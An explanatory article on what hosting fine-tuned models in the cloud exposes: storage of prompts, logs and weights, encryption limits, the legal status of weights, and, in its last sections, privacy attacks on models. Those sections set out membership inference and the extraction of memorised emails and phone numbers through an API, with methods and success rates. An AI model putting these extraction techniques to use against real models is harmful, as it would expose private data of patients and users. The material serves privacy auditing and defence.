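# Model weights and inference logs in the cloud: what they expose and who can obtain them

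## What does a company leave with the cloud when it hosts a model there?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Inference logs are records of the requests people send to a model and the answers it gives. A company that adapts a model and runs it on another firm's computers leaves both with that firm, its host. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and anyone who reads the logs can see what the company's staff and customers typed into it.

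*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes three parties when a model is hosted in the cloud: the owner of the model, the owner of the data sent to it, and the service provider whose machines run it. A company that trains an existing model further on its own data can count as the model's owner. It usually owns the data in the requests too, so both its model and its data are on machines it does not control.

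### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is stored as a set of files containing numbers called weights. To answer a request, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and multiplies these lists by a series of large tables of weights to predict the next token. It repeats this for each token that follows. This process, called inference, doesn't change the weights. Microsoft describes the models on its Foundry hosting service as stateless, meaning that they don't retain prompts (the text of requests) or answers. Any data kept from a request is stored outside the model.

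Most companies cannot afford to train a large model from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune an existing base model, which means training it further on a smaller, usually private, set of examples, such as support tickets paired with good replies. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a new model as large as the base. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, that meant a 350 GB file for each task.

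*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed to freeze the base model and store only the change. For one table of weights, a matrix W with d rows and k columns, full fine-tuning adds an update of the same size, d × k numbers. LoRA restricts the update to the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so the new matrix is W + BA. Whoever runs the training picks the rank r, which is small, and the two matrices together hold r(d + k) numbers. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base, and training adjusts only A and B.

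A full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the two thin matrices have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, which is 128 times fewer. If the company adapts four such matrices in each of a model's 32 layers, or 128 in all, the adapter (the small file of extra weights that turns the base model into the fine-tuned one) holds about 16.8 million numbers. At two bytes per number, it takes up about 34 MB. A base model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB at the same precision, nearly 500 times as much.

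Adapters in actual use can be somewhat larger. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of a model's matrices, but *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 series of experiments by Thinking Machines, got better results by adapting all of them. It reports that an adapter covering all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 0.70 billion numbers at rank 256. At rank 16, that would be about 44 million numbers, or just under 90 MB. Rank 16 is a realistic choice. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, compared ranks on writing up clinical notes and found that rank 8 and above performed as well as full fine-tuning even at 30,000 training examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to do worse. Thinking Machines found the same pattern more widely, with LoRA matching full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but doing worse once the data exceed what the adapter can hold.

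Because adapters are small, a host can serve many of them with little extra storage or memory. Hu and colleagues calculated that storing 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 GB with LoRA, compared with 35 TB for full copies. Thinking Machines notes that a single server can keep many adapters in memory with one base model and use them at the same time, so different customers' adapters may well share a machine.

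An adapter does nothing without its base model. If the base is open, meaning that its maker has published the weights, anyone can download it, so the adapter is the only private part of the fine-tuned model. If the base is closed, a copied adapter is of little use to anyone who cannot also obtain the maker's weights. The host can also add BA to W once and save the result, which avoids extra work at each request. The resulting 16 GB file then also contains the private part, merged into the base weights.

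Fine-tuning on a host's machines leaves other material there too. Fireworks, a company that specialises in hosting open models, offers a managed training service that puts the customer's training examples in storage that Fireworks rents from Google. According to Fireworks' *Secure Training*, the company keeps intermediate checkpoints (snapshots of the weights partway through training) and traces of the job for at most 30 days, and customers can ask for earlier deletion. A customer can also keep the dataset in its own cloud storage and let Fireworks read it there, but the checkpoints still stay with Fireworks. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps the files and records of a fine-tuning job until the customer deletes them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps no training data once the job is finished, according to its *Encryption of custom models*, but it stores and manages the resulting model.

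### The path of one request

Suppose a nurse pastes a patient's history into a clinic's app and asks for a summary. The app sends the request to a router, a service that passes it to one of several hosts. The host sends it to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. The answer travels back the same way, and copies of the request and the answer can remain at every stage.

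The app itself normally saves the conversation so that the nurse can return to it. This copy is stored in the application database, which the clinic or its software supplier controls and which may also run in a cloud. Developers often add a debugging tool that records a trace, a log of every step of the task. Grafana's *Data handling and privacy* lists what one such tool stores: the developer's standing instructions to the model, the messages in and out, the tools the model called, their results, token counts and timing. If the app fetched the patient's laboratory results before answering, the trace contains them even though the nurse never typed them.

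OpenRouter, which runs a routing service, normally stores prompts and answers only if the customer opts in. Customers who let the company use their text get a 1% discount. Even without that consent, OpenRouter may retain material that it flags as possible child abuse imagery, and for certain models either OpenRouter or the host may keep any request to prevent abuse. OpenRouter also stores metadata, meaning data about a request rather than its text, such as the number of tokens and the time taken. It uses a model to categorize a small number of sampled prompts, and keeps the results without any link to the account unless the customer has opted in. OpenRouter states on its support site that customers cannot have their activity logs deleted on request.

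Hosts do most of the deliberate storage, partly to catch misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. These logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of its automatic classifiers. When Microsoft's software detects signs of abuse, it takes a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. Microsoft's human reviewers can open only material that has been flagged or is part of a suspicious pattern. AWS's *Data retention* sets out a broader rule for two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review any of them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Many hosts offer some customers zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers after serving a request.

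Hosts also store text because some features need it. OpenAI's Responses interface, which lets an app continue an earlier exchange, keeps the data for at least 30 days by default. Fireworks holds ordinary requests to open models only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Fireworks' *Zero Data Retention* lists an exception for the company's own Response interface, where it stores the complete conversation for 30 days, including the tools that the model called, unless the developer switches storage off. Two apps with the same host and the same model can leave very different records because of one line of code, which the clinic's managers have probably never seen.

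The request also leaves intermediate results on the GPU. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases of inference. In the first, the machine processes the whole prompt at once and computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. In the second, it generates the answer one token at a time, using these numbers at each step. Caching them avoids recomputing them, and for long documents the cache can take up tens of gigabytes per session. Hosts often keep it in case the next request begins with the same text. Fireworks keeps such caches in volatile memory for several minutes, while OpenAI may store them, encrypted, on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. *LLMs in Cloud* lists prompt leakage between customers as one risk of sharing a cache.

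The customer may also keep its own copy of requests and answers. AWS offers a log of calls to Bedrock, its service for running models, but the log captures only calls that arrive through one of the service's network addresses. It is off by default and goes to storage in the customer's own account. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, each record contains the time, account, region, model, identity of the person or program that made the call, full text of the request and answer, and number of tokens in each. Texts above 100 KB go into separate files. Google's equivalent is also off by default and writes requests and answers to a database table, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. In both cases the cloud provider supplies the storage, but the customer decides whether to keep a log and who on its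 staff can open it.

Records also move from one store to another. Microsoft's Stored completions feature saves pairs of real prompts and answers so developers can build datasets for testing or fine-tuning. The nurse's request may become a test sample and later a training example. If a developer exports the dataset, deleting the original log does not delete the exported copy. Similarly, a database backup made on Monday still contains what a user deletes on Tuesday. Weights are backed up too, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can undo all the protection around the running model.

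### Five hosting arrangements

How much of this an outside firm holds depends on how the company obtains and runs its model. The table compares five common arrangements. An API is an interface that lets one program send requests to another over a network.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the text of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | The maker, or a cloud that runs the maker's model; the customer never has them | The firm that runs the servers, including its misuse reviewers, and any router on the way |
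| Fine-tune of a closed model | The maker or the cloud; the customer has sole use of the fine-tune but typically no file | The firm that runs the servers, which also receives the training examples |
| Open model at a specialist host | Anyone can get the base model; the host has the adapter, and so does the customer if it kept a copy | The host, during processing and in any log it keeps, and any router on the way |
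| Rented machines | The customer, on disks and in memory that belong to the cloud | The customer's staff; the cloud's administrators too, if they can reach the disks or the memory |
| The company's own hardware | The company alone | The company's staff, and any outside tracing service that it uses |

With closed models, the maker and the host are often different firms, and the host sees the requests. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a maker delivers a model to Bedrock, AWS copies the maker's software for running and training it into accounts that AWS operates and the maker cannot enter. The maker therefore sees neither the logs nor the prompts. Microsoft similarly says that prompts, answers and training data from OpenAI's models on Foundry do not reach OpenAI. A company that buys access to the same model from both its maker and a cloud is therefore trusting two firms with its text.

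Customers have the least control over their own weights when they fine-tune a closed model. Microsoft reserves the fine-tuned model for the customer who trained it and lets that customer delete it, but does not let anyone download it from its serverless service (one where the customer manages no machines). The fine-tune also lasts only as long as the base model. OpenAI scheduled its fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to shut down on 23 October 2026. It is also closing self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even active customers can start no new jobs from 6 January 2027, and existing fine-tunes will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Customers who want to keep adapting models themselves will have to do so elsewhere, and open models are one obvious option.

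A company that rents machines installs and runs the inference software itself, so the host no longer keeps misuse logs or caches. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even where the provider's staff cannot log in to a customer's machine, someone can typically still shut it down, duplicate it or change its security settings through administration interfaces. A company can remove the outside administrator only by using its own hardware, and it then has to do all the protecting itself.

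### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

Nearly every host says it encrypts customers' data. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. How much protection it gives depends on where the data are at the time and who has the key.

Encryption at rest scrambles stored files so that someone who steals the disk cannot read them. Fireworks and Microsoft both use AES-256, a standard cipher. The hosting service must still be able to decrypt the files to use them, so an intruder who takes over the service, or an employee with the right permissions, may be able to read them. By default, AWS encrypts customers' fine-tuned models with keys that it owns and that customers cannot view or audit. Customers can instead choose their own key and later withdraw AWS's access to it, but until they do, the service can decrypt the model.

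Encryption in transit protects data on the network between two machines, and the receiving machine decrypts it. OpenAI encrypts data this way between the customer and itself, and between itself and its service providers. A request that passes through a router is decrypted there too. OpenRouter, for example, has to read requests to screen them for child abuse imagery. The machine that decrypts a request may also belong to a firm the customer has never dealt with. The network company Cloudflare decrypts requests sent to OpenAI's American and European regional addresses, and does so inside the chosen region.

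Encryption in use would protect data while a processor works on them, but ordinary inference does not use it. The GPU has to multiply the numbers that represent the prompt by the weights, so it needs the actual values of both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the computation requires full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. Microsoft likewise says in its documentation that fine-tuned models are encrypted at rest "when not deployed for inferencing". Homomorphic encryption, a mathematical technique, allows computation on data without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. The practical alternative is confidential computing, which still decrypts the data, but inside an area of the hardware that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. On an ordinary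 server, the weights and the nurse's request are both readable in memory while the model works on the answer.

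## Why do fine-tuned weights count as intellectual property?

A one-gigabit-per-second connection copies a 90 MB adapter in under a second. Making the adapter takes much longer, because a company has to gather private examples, pay subject experts to write or correct the answers, and test the result until it is fit to use.

Suppose a firm that sells software to clinics fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 30,000 patient notes, and a clinician spends ten minutes writing a good summary of each. That is 5,000 hours of work, or $500,000 at $100 an hour. The computing costs only a few dollars. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so one pass through 30,000 notes of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a rented modern GPU can do in about an hour. Makers of large base models have far more to lose. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation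 in the Trade Secret Context* puts the reported cost of developing "ChatGPT-5" at more than $2 billion.

Lawyers call fine-tuned weights intellectual property, but no single law makes them so. Trade secret law, copyright and contract each give the owner some rights against different people. Patents help little, because an applicant has to publish the invention, and a patent would cover a training method rather than a particular set of weights.

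### Trade secrets

Trade secret law fits stolen weights best. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court. According to Mondaq's summary, the information must have independent economic value because it is not generally known or readily ascertainable, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has nearly the same test: the information must be secret and have commercial value for that reason, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Neither law requires originality or a human author, so a file of numbers that a training program produced can qualify.

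The clinical firm's adapter, which is stored in a cloud bucket (a named storage area), meets the secrecy requirement fairly easily. Training usually starts from random numbers and uses the examples in random order, so even a rival with the same 30,000 notes would end up with different weights. If the base model is open, the firm can claim only the adapter, or the difference between the merged file and the public base. The host's copy does not end the secrecy, provided the host owes the firm confidentiality. Under the EU directive, information is not secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information know it or can easily get it, and sharing the weights with one such host does not make them that widely available.

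Value from secrecy can be harder to show. If anyone could reach the same quality by training on public notes for a few dollars, keeping the weights secret would be worth little. The owner needs evidence, such as test scores against the base model and records of what the summaries cost. In *X.AI v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's AI company xAI tried to block a California law that requires developers to publicly summarize their training data. According to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the court accepted in March 2026 that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but refused an injunction because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The case concerned datasets, but an owner of weights who can say only that fine-tuning is expensive would probably fare no better.

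Owners are likely to have the most trouble showing that they took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a case about software code in which the defendants argued that confidentiality agreements with employees were not enough. The Fourth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, let the claim go ahead, saying that what counts as reasonable depends on the nature of the secret and its context. The ruling helps owners only at the start of a lawsuit, when a court decides whether they have alleged enough. At trial they have to prove that their measures were reasonable.

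Because weights are so easy to copy, it is also harder for their owner to show that it took reasonable measures to protect them. If the firm limits the storage bucket to a few named accounts, records each download and has confidentiality terms with its staff and host, a court would probably find its measures reasonable. The outcome is less certain if forty employees and contractors share one password and the firm keeps no record of who used it. If a wrong setting leaves the bucket open to anyone with its address, the firm has failed to protect the file, and a defendant can also argue under a separate part of the test that the file was readily available. Confidentiality agreements would help little, since the person who found the bucket never signed one.

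A company that makes an error in access control can lose its legal claim to the weights as well as the file. The law does not demand perfect security, and bypassing a company's protections is no defense for a thief. But a company that never restricted access has a much weaker case. The same question now arises for AI agents that act on a company's behalf. In *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, Nealon advises companies to examine their agents' permissions when they update their trade secret protections.

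An owner who passes the whole test still has to connect the secret to the defendant, so it may have a strong case against the person who copied its files but none against the rival who hired that person. xAI also sued OpenAI over material that former employees had allegedly taken. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* recounts the allegation that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that Lin found xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take the secrets. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and that Lin did not let it try again.

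It is also hard to prove that a rival used what was stolen. Beck Reed Riden point out that without deep access to the rival's systems, it may be impossible to tell whether stolen source code contributed to something the rival's model can do. Use of stolen weights should be easier to prove in one respect, because if millions of numbers in the rival's adapter match the owner's, the match cannot be a coincidence. But a thief who trains the copy further changes those numbers, and the owner can compare the two adapters only if a court orders the rival to hand over its file.

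If someone posts the adapter on a public site, the owner can still sue the person who leaked it, and anyone who knew or should have known where it came from. People who download it in good faith are harder to hold liable, and once the file has spread widely, it may no longer be a trade secret. Trade secret law also allows rivals to develop the same thing independently, and it generally allows them to take apart a product they lawfully have. Lawyers disagree about whether these rules permit distillation, in which a rival could train its own model on the answers of the clinical firm's model without accessing the bucket where the weights are stored.

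Criminal law can punish theft that a civil suit would not deter. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets. According to JD Supra's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*, Ding faced up to 10 years in prison on each count of trade secret theft and 15 on each count of economic espionage. The stolen documents described Google's chips and the software that runs its AI data centres, so the case did not test the legal status of weights. No court appears to have ruled on the theft of a fine-tuned model's weights.

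### Do weights have an author?

Copyright would fill some of these gaps. It continues after publication, and an owner can enforce it against someone who copied in good faith. But US copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler spent years trying to register an image that an AI system had made on its own. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear his case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in March 2026, which left the Copyright Office's refusal in place.

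*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) applies the same reasoning to weights. The Copyright Office asks whether a human had "creative control" over the work and "actually formed" its elements. In training, a person chooses the examples, the adapter's rank and the size of each adjustment. An algorithm then sets every number, in a process the paper calls "highly stochastic and semi-automated". Nobody at the clinical firm chose to set a particular weight to 0.0132, or could explain why it has that value.

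A defender of copyright in weights could compare them to compiled software. Copyright covers both the source code that programmers write and the machine code that a program called a compiler produces from it. The comparison is imperfect because weights are not translated from a human-written original. Photography may be a closer parallel, since a photographer chooses the subject, light and moment and leaves the rest to a machine. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make the trainer an author.

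In 1991, in a dispute over a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that effort alone earns no copyright. The 5,000 hours in the example therefore count only so far as the clinicians produced something original, which they probably did when they wrote the summaries. The firm may thus have a better claim to its training set than to its weights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* notes that datasets for fine-tuning a model to a specific field are more likely than others to qualify as collective works, which copyright protects for the selection and arrangement of their contents. If outside clinicians wrote the summaries, the firm also needs a contract that transfers their rights.

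The same paper suggests that if training compresses a copyrighted dataset into the weights, copyright might protect the weights too, as a copy of the dataset or as a work derived from it. For the clinical firm, this would mean that anyone who copies the adapter also copies the clinicians' summaries. The argument works only if the adapter actually contains the summaries. Courts have begun to rule on whether weights contain training data, in cases about models trained on other people's works.

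### Do weights contain copies of the training works?

Two European courts reached different conclusions within a week. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters, against OpenAI over song lyrics. The court found that both the model's memorisation of the lyrics and its output of them in response to users' prompts were acts of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that this exception covered preparing training data, but not training the model itself.

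The Munich court inferred that the models contained the lyrics because simple prompts produced them, and it rejected coincidence as an explanation. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) translates the court as finding that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models". The court thought it did not need to settle how memorisation works in detail. It did not matter that nobody can read the lyrics by looking at the weights, since a person cannot read a music file without a player either.

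A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London had ruled on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim during the trial because it admitted there was no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). Its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" of Getty's works, which UK law forbids people to import or deal in.

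The court agreed with Getty that an imported "article" can be intangible, so a downloaded set of weights can qualify (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But Getty lost on the next point. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) reports the judge's finding that exposure to Getty's pictures during training had altered the weights, which stored patterns and features but never the pictures' visual information.

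The Munich and London courts disagreed partly because they had different evidence. Mondaq's *German and UK Courts Diverge on Whether AI Models Infringe Copyright* points out that the London court had no evidence like GEMA's, which showed near-identical copies in answer to simple prompts. The Munich judges were also deciding whether OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics, while the London judge was deciding whether the model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported. Both courts could be right about the model before them, since one model may hold copies of some works while another holds none. They still disagree on how readily to treat a pattern in the weights as a stored work.

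Munich Regional Court I took the same approach in July 2026, when GEMA won most of a case against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), GEMA used prompts that named only the title, lyrics and style of six musical works, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". It repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times and documented the outputs that most resembled the originals. This method favours the claimant, because the best match from up to 176 attempts is weak evidence of what a typical user would get, but the court had no doubt that people would recognise the songs. It held that storing the model on servers in Germany was itself a reproduction. The orders in the court's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) also forbid Suno to have third parties carry out the prohibited acts, which could matter to any company that hosts such a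 model for someone else.

None of these rulings is final. OpenAI has appealed, and Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expect the appeal to centre on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. Suno can appeal too. In London, the trial judge gave Getty permission to appeal. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if it contains no copy, and Tobitt reports that the judge said this question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The appeal, listed for 10 November 2026, cannot settle whether training in Britain would infringe copyright, because the High Court never decided that claim. Mondaq's *Getty Granted Permission to Appeal Secondary Copyright Infringement Findings* notes that the judge had wording added to the order to make this clear.

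The EU's Court of Justice may not resolve the matter soon either. In its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher objects to how Google's Gemini chatbot uses news articles. Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court but cannot bind it, delivered the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) on 3 November. He considers that training involves acts of reproduction, but he finds the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained on Like Company's articles. He also calls some of his views on such matters provisional. The court could decide the case without discussing what trained weights contain.

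The US Copyright Office takes the broad view that anything weights contain is a fixed copy, because the weights are fixed in a tangible medium. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that courts will find a copy of a work in a model only where the work is straightforward to extract. They call this the most likely result under current law but an unsatisfying policy. Under that test, the clinical firm could claim that its adapter contains copies of its summaries only if a few ordinary prompts could extract them, which would create a more serious problem by exposing patient information.

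### What a contract with the host gives the customer

Because copyright in weights is so uncertain, a customer who fine-tunes a closed model depends heavily on the host's terms. These usually give the customer sole use of the fine-tune, which stops the host from offering the clinical firm's model to a competitor. Sole use is still less than ordinary ownership, because an owner can take the thing elsewhere. Customers of Microsoft's serverless service cannot do that with a fine-tune. A customer who withdraws its key from AWS stops AWS from running the model, but gets no copy to run elsewhere.

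When OpenAI retires a base model, a customer whose fine-tune stops working keeps its examples and test results but has to pay to train again on another model. Customers of a specialist host such as Fireworks are in a better position because the base model is open. A customer with a copy of its adapter can load it at another host that runs the same base model. Whether a customer can take its fine-tune elsewhere therefore depends more on having the file and on the base model being available at another host than on whether the contract contains the word "own".

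Not having a copy of the weights can also weaken a customer's trade secret claim. The EU directive protects whoever lawfully controls the secret, and a customer who can use or delete the weights but never see them has only partial control. US law is broader because it counts someone who holds a licence in a secret as an owner. Under either law, the customer's claim to its training examples is simpler than its claim to the weights.

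The clinical firm's contracts don't bind an outsider who breaks into the host and copies the adapter. The firm may have a claim against the host, but cloud contracts often cap the host's liability at what the customer paid over the previous year. If the firm pays $2,000 a month, such a cap would limit its claim to $24,000, a twentieth of what the summaries cost.

### What an open base model's licence passes on

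An open model comes with a licence, and its conditions can still apply after a company fine-tunes the weights. Many open models use Apache 2.0, a common software licence with few conditions. It lets a company modify the model, sell the result and keep its changes private. If the company distributes the modified model, it has to include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files it changed.

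Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 goes further. As between the company and Meta, the company owns the modifications it makes. But if it distributes a model built from Llama, it must start the model's name with "Llama" and display "Built with Llama". It must also follow Meta's rules on acceptable use. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission. If the company breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the company must then delete the model and stop using it. The company would still own its adapter, but it could no longer lawfully run it on the base model it was made for.

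These conditions clearly cover a merged file, which contains Meta's weights along with the company's. An adapter contains none of Meta's weights, and whether it counts as a modification of Llama is open to argument. The doubt about human authorship is also a problem for the licence. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* concludes that model makers' claims to own their weights are weak for this reason. If nobody holds copyright in weights, Meta can enforce its conditions as a contract against people who accepted them, but has a weaker claim against someone who got the file elsewhere.

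A licence also cannot grant rights that the model's maker does not have. If a Llama model contains a memorised novel, Meta's permission to copy the weights does not cover copying the novel. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the example of a company that downloads the weights of a Llama 3 model to its own server. If the law treats the weights as a copy of a work, the download makes another copy and may infringe. A company that merges its adapter into such a base model and sends the file to three hosts would then have made several more copies.

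### The case against strong protection

Many scholars would be content for copyright in weights to stay weak. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post by critics of the first Munich ruling, gives one reason for caution by arguing that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" when it treated statistical representations as fixed copies, and so undermined the exception for text and data mining. A company that welcomes the Munich reasoning because it might protect its own examples has to accept the rest of it, including liability for every song and article its base model has memorised.

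Fairness is another objection to copyright in weights. Developers have trained many base models on works without their authors' consent, and often defend this by saying that a model learns patterns and does not store the works. It would be odd to then let developers own those patterns for the length of a copyright, which can run to 95 years in the United States. The objection has less force against the clinical firm, which paid for its summaries, but it would be hard for copyright law to protect the firm's weights and not the base model's.

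Trade secret protection also has drawbacks. If xAI's argument in the *Bonta* case had succeeded, developers could have used trade secret law to avoid telling the public what they trained on. Suits over departing employees can also discourage engineers from changing jobs. In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers said companies are turning to such suits partly because AI technologies have relatively little other legal protection. Stronger copyright might make companies less reliant on these suits, but it would also restrict people who obtained the weights honestly.

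The case for a new intellectual property right in fine-tuned weights looks weak. The firm earns back its money by running the model as a service, which it can do as long as the file stays private, and trade secret law already forbids theft. But the firm cannot use that law to recover a file from an unknown intruder or to make a published file secret again. A new copyright would help somewhat if the file were published, but hardly at all against the intruder, because the firm would first have to find them.

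## What can be learned from the weights themselves?

Someone who steals the clinical firm's adapter and downloads the open base model it belongs to can summarise patient notes as well as the firm can. The thief may also learn what was in the patient notes used to train the adapter. Training adjusts the weights to make the training examples more probable, and the weights can retain some of the exact wording. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the data for a fine-tune may take up less than 1 GB, which a model can easily memorise. If the firm fine-tunes on its own logs, those data include what its users typed.

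Memorisation means that a model has stored training text in its weights in a form that someone could recover. Extraction means recovering that text, for example by getting the model to produce a phone number the attacker did not know. In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and tries to work out whether the model trained on it. This can also do harm. If a firm trained a model only on letters from an HIV clinic, someone with an innocuous appointment letter could use membership inference to learn that its recipient is a patient there.

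### Comparing two models on one sentence

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Anyone who can read these probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to write a particular text, and someone who has both the fine-tuned model and its base can compare the two:

log p(text | fine-tuned) − log p(text | base)

The result is positive if fine-tuning made the text more likely. Suppose the firm's notes include the sentence "Ana Ruiz stopped warfarin in March". The table shows invented probabilities for each word, given the words before it, and treats each word as one token.

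| Word | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Ruiz | 0.002 | 0.5 | 250 |
| stopped | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| warfarin | 0.001 | 0.2 | 200 |
| in | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| March | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

Multiplying the ratios shows that the fine-tuned model is 25 million times as likely to write the sentence. The natural logarithms of the two probabilities differ by −11.5 − (−28.5) = 17.0.

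That number alone does not prove that the sentence was in the training data, because fine-tuning on clinical notes makes all clinical sentences more likely. The attacker also needs the score of a similar sentence that the firm never used, such as "Tom Beck stopped warfarin in March". If that sentence scores 8.5, the general style of the notes accounts for about half of Ana Ruiz's score. Most of the rest comes from "Ruiz" and "warfarin", the words that identify her and her treatment. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of test and sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags at most 10% of texts outside the training set.

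The same difference can show what kind of work a model was meant to do. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) averages the difference over many examples of a task and treats a large average as a sign that someone fine-tuned the model on that task.

A thief with the adapter can make this comparison for any text, but an API customer often cannot. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) left closed models out of its tests partly because these models do not output detailed token probabilities.

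### Ranking guesses at a secret

Suppose one of the notes contains a nine-digit insurance number. There are a billion candidates, and an attacker can sort them by the probability the model gives to each. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a measure called exposure, which depends on where the true number comes in this list:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

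If the true number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1) = 29.9 bits, and the attacker's first guess is right. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits, and the attacker needs 1,000 guesses. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses. A model that never saw the number would put it at a random place in the list, so its exposure would be below 1 bit half the time.

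Scoring a billion candidates takes a long time, so researchers usually estimate exposure from a sample. Marek and colleagues planted made-up secrets in the training data and compared them with 256 similar ones they had left out.

Exposure depends on when a model sees a secret as well as how often. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to rewrite emails, with secret codes planted in the training data. Each code appeared eight times. Moving these appearances from roughly the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80 bits, which corresponds to needing about one-twelfth as many guesses to find a code.

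### What an attacker can extract through an API

Early work on extraction mostly concerned base models. In 2021, for example, Carlini and colleagues showed that OpenAI's GPT-2 could reproduce training text word for word. Fine-tuned models are often easier targets because companies train them on small datasets and may go through the data several times.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how many times a secret has to appear in the training data before a model reproduces it. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion weights, using rank-16 adapters and three passes through the data. They added 800 different email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated 1 to 50 times, to 75,000 ordinary examples. The attacker knew the text just before the secret and prompted the model to complete it, which requires only API access.

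The models almost never revealed secrets that appeared only once in the training data. When secrets appeared five times, Google's Gemma-2-2B revealed 47% of them and Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B revealed 16%. At ten appearances, the rates were 88% and 64%. Gemma-3-1B revealed almost none until 20 appearances, when its rate was 8%, rising to 62% at 50 appearances. To check that repetition was the cause, Noor and colleagues retrained Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 secrets at different frequencies. It revealed none of them at one appearance, 36% at five and 90% at ten.

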